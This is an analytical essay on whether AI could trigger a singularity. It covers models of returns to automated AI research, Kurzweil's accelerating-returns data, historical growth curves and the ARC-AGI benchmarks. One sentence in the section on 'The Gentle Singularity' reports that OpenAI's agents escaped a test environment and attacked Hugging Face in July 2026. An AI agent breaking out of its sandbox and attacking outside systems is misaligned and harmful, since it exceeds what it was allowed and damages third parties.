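If the number of human researchers stays constant, the growth rate falls as the software level A rises. With β = 0.5, the growth rate falls by 29% each time A doubles, so a company has to keep hiring researchers to maintain the same growth rate.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the formula, and including the constant of proportionality in c, gives

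growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. The table works through two cases, both with λ = 0.6.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| λ − β | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| Change in the growth rate when A doubles | about +7% | about −10% |
| Research effort needed to keep the same pace after A doubles | 1.78 times as much | 2.38 times as much |
| Research effort available after A doubles | 2 times as much | 2 times as much |
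| Returns to research, λ/β | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The ratio λ/β, often written *r*, measures the returns to research. When *r* is above 1, each doubling of the software supplies more research effort than the next doubling needs, so progress accelerates. This resembles the chain reaction in Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where each improvement leads to more than one further improvement.

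The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference λ − β determines how quickly it accelerates. In the favourable case above, the software has to double ten times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling took six months, all ten would take almost four years, which is much slower than the word "explosion" suggests.

Chan, Winter and colleagues, from several universities and AI companies, get a much faster result in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They use average estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Software efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months, so they calculate that progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But a λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, while Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ can't exceed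 1. Halving both λ and β leaves *r* unchanged but lengthens the year and a half to about 32 months.

### Estimates of the returns to research

If software and research effort have both grown steadily, *r* is the number of times software doubled for each doubling of effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency on a fixed set of tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, while the number of staff at the leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an *r* of 1.07.

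Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made one in a 2025 paper on whether automating AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion. Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, made another with Tom Houlden. The estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill came from work at Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
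|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several | Not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges run from below 1 to above it. More studies of the same kind may not help much. Compute grew along with staff throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make *r* too high. They also note that most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make *r* too low.

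*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 20% to explosive growth two years after high-level machine intelligence is achieved.

### Thorstad's critique

In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis requires very fast growth to continue for a long time, and that its defenders haven't given enough evidence for such a strong claim. He expects growth to slow because good ideas become harder to find, because the slowest part of a process holds up the rest, and because physical resources run out. He adds that in fields such as chess and Go, steady gains in performance have required exponential growth in computing power.

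He is right that Good and Chalmers don't establish the growth their arguments require. But rising difficulty alone doesn't refute them, because β already measures it. The supply of AI researchers can grow faster than ideas become harder to find. Physical limits rule out infinite growth, which few proponents expect, but they don't show that growth will stop near the human level.

Ord's paper suggests an answer to the point about chess. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, a logarithmic scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 100 points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78% a year. Both are reasonable measures of the same progress, which weakens Thorstad's evidence. This doesn't support the opposite view, however, because neither scale measures how much better a system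 becomes at AI research.

### Experiments need compute

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and having better ideas doesn't give them more chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research in general as a mixture of thinking, weighted 0.7, and physical inputs such as equipment, weighted 0.3, based on labour's share of research spending. If only the thinking grows, the condition for acceleration becomes 0.7 × λ > β. The favourable case in the table then fails, because 0.42 is less than 0.5, and each doubling of the software slows growth by about 5% instead of speeding it up by 7%.

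Extra thinking may replace experiments more easily than this, or hardly at all. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four AI companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. They used these responses to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input replaces another. If it is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, however many AI researchers there are.

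Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw compute. But the companies' models were also growing, so a full-size experiment required more and more compute. When they counted full-size experiments instead, the estimate was about zero, meaning that extra researchers would be useless without more experiments.

The data are too limited to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments each company could run, which the second estimate depends on. A better test would be to check whether small experiments reliably predict what works at full scale, as scaling laws show they sometimes do.

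### Each round takes time

Chan and colleagues note that the training runs behind leading models can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time, and proves that growth can't reach infinity on a definite date unless this time shrinks rapidly toward zero. He thinks that is very unlikely.

This objection is strong against a mathematical singularity but weaker against an intelligence explosion, because even with a fixed generation time, each round can bring a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as rounds got shorter, continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate once they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

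### Work that only people can do

The tenfold limit on a project with one human step in ten assumes that more of one task can't make up for less of another. Tadepalli thinks tasks can partly replace each other. With his preferred elasticity of 0.61, the limit rises to about 370-fold, so how much this bottleneck matters depends heavily on a number he borrows from models of the wider economy.

The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. An explosion is therefore possible in Tadepalli's model even though AI never does quite everything, as long as the human share of the work shrinks fast enough. He uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast it shrinks, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. For each doubling of research effort, the limit doubles about 3.45 times, well above the one doubling an explosion requires.

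An explosion in Tadepalli's model requires both this condition and the one on efficiency. He ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving mattered more than all the other inputs together.

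The figure of 3.45 may be too high, since it assumes that real research resembles METR's tasks. Tadepalli uses 50% horizons and argues that 80% horizons would give the same answer because the two have grown at the same rate. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the 80% horizon seems to have grown much more slowly than the 50% horizon, and putting that rate into his formula gives about 0.6, which is too low for an explosion. The OpenAI figures are too rough to overturn his result, but the 80% horizon matters because a model that fails at a task half the time hasn't really automated it.

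### If intelligence isn't one thing

Good's argument seems to need a single quantity called intelligence that rises with each generation. Chalmers's version needs only an ability, such as programming, that helps to create more of itself, and a link between that ability and other things people care about. He finds such a link more plausible for science than for happiness.

The economic models count how much work AI can do instead of measuring its intelligence. Ord points out that they really describe a "labour explosion". Tadepalli objects to their assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, which implies that some number of first-year students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

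There could therefore be a threshold even if intelligence isn't a single ability, but crossing it might improve AI at only some tasks. AI could become vastly better at making efficient software and remain poor at tasks where nobody can readily check the answer. Showing that it would reach superintelligence, meaning ability in nearly all cognitive work, would require a further argument.

### Before and after full automation

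AI can speed up research long before it can do all the research itself. If AI tools double the research effort of a fixed human staff and λ is 0.6, progress immediately becomes 52% faster. But if the tools then stop improving and β is 0.5, the rising difficulty of new ideas cancels the gain after the software has doubled 1.2 times. AI therefore has to keep increasing its contribution to sustain the faster pace.

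If human and AI effort can be added together, this becomes self-sustaining at a definite point. If AI supplies a share *s* of the total effort, a 1% improvement in the software raises total effort by *s*%. The growth rate then increases only if λ × *s* is greater than β, that is, if *s* is greater than 1/*r*. When *r* is 1.2, AI has to supply more than 83% of the effort. The threshold is 93% with Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07, and 53% with Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models. If *r* is 1 or less, the growth rate doesn't increase even when AI supplies all the effort.

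Even then, full automation could bring a huge burst of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than current models. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate divides the 10 trillion or so tokens OpenAI can generate each day by the 500,000 tokens that a day of research takes, and Chan and colleagues say it could be ten times too high or too low.

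Suppose automation raises research effort only 100-fold, with λ = 0.6 and the unfavourable β of 0.75. The growth rate jumps about 16-fold, then falls by 10% with each doubling of the software. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take about as long as one doubling took before automation. This calculation ignores shortages of compute, and nobody has tested the formula on such a large and sudden increase in effort. But on this calculation, an *r* below 1 doesn't rule out several years' progress in a few months.

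Full automation of research would differ in kind from partial automation because the number of human researchers would no longer limit the pace. A company could then expand its research workforce by making its software more efficient, and only chips, experiments and the difficulty of the problems would still limit progress.

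## The view that the singularity is accelerating technology

On this view, people have for centuries used each generation of tools to build the next one more quickly. AI continues that process without crossing any threshold, so a singularity doesn't occur on a single day. Engineers designed the first computers on paper, and workers assembled them by hand. Ray Kurzweil wrote in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that computers by then worked out many details of the next generation's design. Nobody can date the change, because engineers handed over a little more of the work each time. AI systems that write the code for training AI systems continue this trend.

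The case is strong partly because it assumes only that better tools will keep making it easier to build better tools. It doesn't require a machine that outperforms people at everything, or AI research that runs without people. The industrial revolution shows that this kind of feedback can transform the world even if historians can't agree on when it began.

### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes two feedback loops. In the first, better methods from one stage of technology help people develop the next, which makes progress exponential. In the second, people spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate itself. Progress from any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off. Kurzweil expects a new method to take over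 each time, so that exponential growth continues.

His best data are on computing. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. The calculations per second that $1,000 would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

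He explains this pattern with a small model. Computing power per dollar, *V*, is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge grows by an amount proportional to *N* × *V*, where *N* is spending on computing. Dividing that growth by *W* gives

growth rate of W = c × N

where *c* is a constant. If spending stays the same, growth is exponential. If spending itself grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and the result is a double exponential. All the acceleration beyond ordinary exponential growth therefore comes from rising spending. In the research formula behind the threshold view, this is the borderline case where returns to research are exactly 1.

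Some of Kurzweil's forecasts can now be checked. He estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and $1,000 of hardware to reach it around 2023. IBM's Sequoia supercomputer reached it in 2012. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, does about 2 × 10¹⁴ low-precision operations per second for each $1,000, a hundredth of the forecast. On Kurzweil's curve, that shortfall is a delay of only about six years.

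His wider claim, that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, is much harder to check because there is no agreed way to measure progress. He wrote that the twenty-first century would therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. By the same rule, progress in 2026 should be nearly six times as fast as in 2001. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, applies the law mainly to information technologies, which is easier to defend. It keeps his earlier predictions of human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

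### "The Gentle Singularity"

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was past the event horizon, though daily life looked much the same. He attributed this to people getting used to new abilities, which amaze them at first, then become routine, and soon are the minimum they expect. McKay, in *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, highlights Altman's image of progress as a smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

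Altman describes several feedback loops. AI tools help researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". The money AI earns pays for more data centres, and robots may eventually build other robots. An article from the University of Sydney objects that people still start each of these rounds of improvement. That is a good reason to deny that AI improves itself independently, but the feedback loops Altman describes don't require it to.

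In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk also declared that the singularity had come, and he repeated the claim four months later. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, who disagreed. Jackson would expect a singularity to include AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself, but these agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

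Altman doesn't say what result would count against his account. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, each new capability can count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. The account needs such a test, and the obvious candidate is a lasting slowdown. "This is the moment" also fits badly with a smooth curve, because the same could be said of last year or next year.

Altman and Kurzweil are closer than Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests in contrasting Altman's gradual change with Kurzweil's unmistakable break. Kurzweil's curve has no mathematical break either, and he wrote that the change looks abrupt only to people with today's limited minds. They differ more about how people will cope. Kurzweil expects people to lose track of progress unless they merge with machines, while Altman thinks people can adapt to almost anything.

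Zvi Mowshowitz attacks that optimism in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He argues that building superintelligence would make the world strange, even if the world looks normal when we are close to it. Altman offers the reassurance that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, but people also did so in 1000 BCE. In chess, teams of people and programs beat programs alone for a while, until the people no longer added anything. These are strong objections to the word "gentle", but they don't show that the change would be sudden, since the human contribution to chess also shrank gradually.

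### Why an exponential has no special point

The "knee" of an exponential curve moves when someone rescales the chart, and a short calculation shows why. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, its size after *t* months is 2^(t/d), so

size at (t + s) = 2^(s/d) × size at t

Moving forward a given number of months along an exponential curve multiplies every value by the same constant, so an observer who moves forward and rescales the vertical axis to match gets the old chart back. With a doubling time of seven months, for example, the quantity will be 32 times as large in 35 months and was a thirty-second of its present size 35 months ago, whatever the date. The curve therefore looks flat behind and steep ahead from every point on it. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, the curve is a straight line with no bend.

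Each doubling also adds slightly more than all the growth before it. The claim that the next few years will bring more progress than all of history can therefore be true on every date, and is no reason to think the present is unusual.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) describes exponential growth as symmetric in time, meaning that no date is special. Hyperbolic growth lacks this symmetry because it reaches infinity at a particular date.

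Kurzweil's double exponential falls between the two. In the formula he fitted to his computing data, the growth rate doubles about every 57 years, so the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000. Each point on the curve has its own doubling time, from which someone could work out the date, but no point marks a break.

### Whether history has accelerated smoothly

Technology has accelerated over thousands of years. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists the doubling times of world economic output, using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong.

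| Year in which output finished doubling | Years the doubling took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The time output takes to double stopped getting shorter in about 1975. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) finds that output doubled again between 2000 and 2019, which is no faster than before. The long record is therefore much stronger evidence that technology sped up for centuries than that it is still speeding up.

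Growth may not have sped up smoothly either. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fits two million years of output with three periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Each grew roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he estimates that the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, sixty times faster than the farming economy did, and expects the doubling time to settle at about six years. Another hundredfold jump would cut it to about three weeks. He says his results only weakly suggest such a jump, which is fair because he is generalising from two past transitions.

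Hanson's history looks more like a series of thresholds than one accelerating curve. But in his model, the change from farming to industry was fairly smooth, because industry added to farming instead of replacing it. Even a change of growth mode can take generations, and the people living through it may be unable to date it to a particular day.

Michael Kremer's 1993 population model offers an explanation for smooth acceleration. Any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so a larger population produces more inventions for everyone. For most of history, better technology meant more food, and more food meant more people. The population's growth rate was therefore roughly proportional to its size, which gives hyperbolic growth. Kremer found that this fitted population estimates going back a million years. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another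 about 12,000 years ago. By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology, as his model predicts. This comparison is valuable evidence because it doesn't depend on the shape of a single growth curve.

Roodman adds chance to the model, so that events such as plagues can change the path of growth. He fitted it to world output, which rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. In the fitted model, output reaches infinity at a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman takes this as a sign that a system that grows faster as it gets bigger is unstable and could collapse as well as boom, rather than as a forecast he believes.

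His model also fits less well than its headline result suggests. When he used only the data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of his simulated futures. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, so the industrial revolution seems to have broken the earlier pattern. Output was then surprisingly low at all four dates since 1990.

Kremer's and Roodman's results are not independent evidence. Most people before 1800 lived barely above subsistence, so early estimates of output are largely population estimates multiplied by a fixed income. A comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, apparently by Roodman, concedes that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may reveal no more than argument in words.

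The acceleration most likely ended because richer people chose to have fewer children. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) reports that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. He argues that growth accelerated when extra output led to more people, and stopped accelerating when it no longer did. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) argues that AI could restore this feedback loop by letting people turn money into researchers. If so, long-run history supports the claim that growth will accelerate again if AI can do researchers' work. The threshold view depends on much the same condition.

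### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Animals in a crowded habitat compete, so a larger population usually grows more slowly. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, reasoned that people can communicate and form coalitions until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature. More people might then mean faster growth. They fitted an equation based on this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and used it to calculate when the population would become infinite.

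The fitted curve was a hyperbola, with population equal to roughly 180 billion divided by the years left and a typical error of about 7%. The best-fitting date for infinity was 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. That falls in the middle of November, but the exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported in 1960 that he didn't really expect an infinite population.

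The paper calculates that, with the population figures of their day, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula seems to get more accurate with each test. The table compares it with what happened next, using United Nations estimates.

| Middle of the year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
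|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

Population growth fell below the rate the formula required long before population itself fell below the curve. Growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula required only 1.7%. By 1980, the formula required 2.1%, and actual growth had fallen to about 1.8%. Population had built up enough of a lead that it was still ahead of the formula in 1994, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* It fell behind soon afterwards. Anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the change about twenty years late. Umpleby, for example, lists a 1987 article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

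The trend ended because people had fewer children, not because of famine or lack of space. Von Foerster and colleagues had argued that technology would keep feeding people for at least three more generations, and that only a deliberate cut in births, to just above two children per family, could stop the growth. The average has since fallen from about five children to a little over two, mostly because people wanted smaller families, though some governments used force. The formula had worked for two thousand years, but it failed within a few decades because better technology no longer led to more people, even though more people still produced more technology.

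A better fit wouldn't have solved the problem. Yakovenko finds that population followed a hyperbola only from about 1700 to 2000, after much slower growth. Population has since left that curve, but the data still don't settle what comes next. He predicts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, while the United Nations expected in 2024 a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

### Milestones, complexity and the cost of ideas

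Kurzweil also supports his law with lists of milestones, such as the first cells, fire, the wheel and the internet, which come closer together as they approach the present. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose own list Kurzweil used, objects that choosing milestones is subjective and that recent events seem more important than they are. If people remember one great change from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10, the gaps shrink tenfold each time, and change seems to speed up toward today. But people in 1900 who remembered the past in the same way would have seen change speed up toward 1900. This is a serious problem for the milestones but hardly affects the data on computing, because prices and speeds don't depend on anyone's judgement of importance.

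Modis also expects the pace of change to follow an S-curve and slow down. Kurzweil answers that new methods replace exhausted ones. This has happened several times in computing, but that does not guarantee that the next method will arrive in time to prevent a slowdown.

In a 2011 article with the computer scientist Mark Greaves, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that a "complexity brake" could slow progress. The more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to learn more. Allen thought that human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought, which doesn't arrive on an exponential schedule. He may be right about neuroscience, but language models acquired many human abilities before scientists had that understanding. The brake slows one route to AI, and it has less force if developers can train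 a system they don't fully understand.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This is the best evidence against Kurzweil's model, in which the growth rate is proportional to spending. Under that model, an eighteenfold increase in effort should have made progress 18 times faster, but the pace stayed the same. The comparison isn't exact, because Kurzweil's measure is broader than transistor counts and includes better chip designs.

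Bloom and colleagues' result implies that steady exponential growth can continue only if research effort on chips doubles about every ten years. Companies would eventually run out of people to do that research, but AI researchers could remove that limit.

### Whether "singularity" is the right word

If no point on the curve is special, "singularity" may be the wrong name. In CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten points out that a bank account earning 1% a year also grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 years. Computing grows faster, but its growth curve has the same shape. Felten knows of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity.

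He goes too far when he adds that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Christiano replied in the comments that annual population growth had risen from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He agrees that growth rates can't rise forever, but thinks the useful question is whether they can still reach 10% or 100% a year. He says most people would call that a singularity, even though nothing becomes infinite.

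Christiano's version gives "singularity" a measurable meaning. Davidson similarly defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, which would double it in about two years and eight months. The cut-off is arbitrary, as it is for a heatwave, but people could check whether growth had passed it. By that standard, Altman's and Musk's announcements were premature. Without such a standard, "accelerating change" describes the claim better than "singularity", because it doesn't suggest a date.

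### How the two views differ

| | Accelerating technology | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over the last human part of AI research | Progress continues on roughly the same curve | Progress speeds up sharply or begins to sustain its own acceleration |
| AI never takes over that part | Technology as a whole still speeds up | No intelligence explosion |
| Where the speed-up appears | In many technologies, which help one another | In AI first |
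| Old trends as a guide to the future | Still useful | Unreliable once AI crosses the threshold |

Before AI can do all of its own research, both views predict faster progress in AI, so faster progress is weak evidence for either. The two views would be easier to tell apart afterwards. A sudden tenfold rise in the pace of AI research would be hard to explain as a continuation of the old trend. Full automation with no change of pace would be strong evidence against the threshold view. A slow acceleration would fit both views, and is a real possibility if the returns to research are only slightly above 1.

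Kurzweil tries to combine smooth acceleration with a sudden jump in the pace of progress. In the same 2001 essay, he imagines scientists who think a thousand times faster than people and fit a millennium of progress into a year. On his own fitted curve for computing, the growth rate doubles every 57 years, so the rate would take about 570 years to rise a thousandfold. If such scientists appeared this century, progress would rise above the smooth curve he uses to predict them.

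### Choices that close gradually

A smooth process can still pass a point of no return. The event horizon, Altman's own metaphor, is an example. In Einstein's theory, a traveller who crosses the horizon of a very large black hole feels nothing unusual there, but can never come back.

Mowshowitz doesn't expect a single moment when somebody presses a button and hands over control to AI, but he still finds it useful to speak of a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. When that point comes depends on how quickly people can respond as well as on the technology. Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law. If AI capability doubles every two years, the law will apply to systems twice as capable as those its drafters studied. If it doubles every four months, the systems will be 64 times as capable. A shorter doubling time can therefore leave too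 little time for some decisions, even if capability never jumps suddenly.

People can also lose a choice through many small, sensible steps. For example, a country with 100 specialists who read medical scans might let AI take over the work and stop training replacements. If 8% of the remaining specialists retire each year, and the country needs at least 30 of them to train a new generation, it loses that ability after about 14 years. Only two or three specialists retire that year, fewer than in any earlier year.

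## Whether test results show general ability

An AI system that scores high on a benchmark may have an ability that transfers to other tasks, or it may only be good at the kind of task tested. People who say AGI has arrived usually assume that the ability transfers, while critics suspect that developers trained the system on thousands of similar tasks. The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best case for examining this disagreement because Chollet built them to reward learning instead of practice. Brockman also relied on them in a September post, reproduced by Information Age, that called ARC-AGI-3 "now saturated".

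### Three versions of ARC-AGI

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each at most 30 cells by 30. A single rule, such as filling every closed shape with red, turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which takes a person about 30 seconds. Chollet released the puzzles in 2019 and gave each its own rule so that memorised answers would be useless.

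ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It keeps the grids but combines several rules in one task, and people take about five minutes per task. Its designers also wanted to exclude brute-force search, which had won the first ARC-AGI-1 competition. ARC Prize (2025) described the tasks as easy for people and hard for AI, and meant them to expose weaknesses that making models larger would not fix by itself.

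ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is a set of games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A player might discover that one key moves a small square, that touching a bar changes the square's shape, and that the level ends when the shape matches one in the corner. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They published 25 games and kept 110 secret. They made the secret games harder and different in kind so that practice on the public ones would help little.

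The score depends on how many actions a system takes as well as on whether it wins:

level score = (*h*/*a*)²

Here *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the system took, not counting any thinking between moves. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 100, it gets 1% for that level. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, a system that matched the baseline on the first two, took twice as many actions on the next two and failed the last would score 32%, although it finished four of the five levels.

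### How the scores rose

| Version | Human result | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 64% on average | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024), 75.7% (o3, December 2024), 98.5% (several models, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 60% on average | 3.0% (o3, April 2025) | 52.9% (GPT-5.2), 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 100% is the baseline, but the average tester probably scored about 48% on the public games | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026), 100% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |

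The human average for ARC-AGI-1 comes from H-ARC, a study in which 316 people attempted the 400 public evaluation tasks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes the study. The human average for ARC-AGI-2 comes from *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, and the latest AI scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

Increasing model size alone did little to raise scores on ARC-AGI-1. Developers made their base models more than 10,000 times larger between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score by any method had reached only about 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Scores jumped with the reasoning model o3, although Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), noted that OpenAI had trained it on the public training tasks.

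Later models may have had far more practice than that. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions gave the colours only as numbers and never mentioned ARC, but the model still matched the numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data. A developer could also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions a program accepts. The secret puzzles would then not be very new to the model.

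Results from smaller models suggest that skill at the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 transfers poorly to the games of ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the human average, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. The scoring exaggerates the contrast, since a system that finished every level but took four times as many actions as humans would get only about 6%. Even so, a good score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't guarantee that a model can learn a simple game efficiently.

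The 100% human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 describes a capable player rather than an average one. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The baseline comes only from people who completed the level. ARC Prize also tested 414 candidate games and kept 135, so it selected for games that suit people. momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between 100% for people and less than 1% for AI systems "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to produce a striking result. That criticism is too harsh, because the rules are public and even the average tester did far better than the AI systems of March.

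### The dispute over the harness

Astra's two scores come from the same secret games, but the test setups differ in what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness passes on only the notes the model chooses to write down and discards its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter returns that reasoning to the model with each request and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for different levels of reasoning.

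| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than without the adapter at maximum effort. The adapter runs also cost less, so a smaller budget alone doesn't explain the lower standard score.

OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra's release. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders report that the harness discarded the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, after every move, so it had to work out each game afresh. The model also could no longer see its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. They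 argue that ChatGPT customers get these settings, so a test without them does not measure the product people use.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because every company's model gets the same conditions, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. It has also worried that harness designers supply the intelligence themselves. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but in another game it scored 0% both ways. The harness's designers had worked from a few public games, and their strategies didn't carry over.

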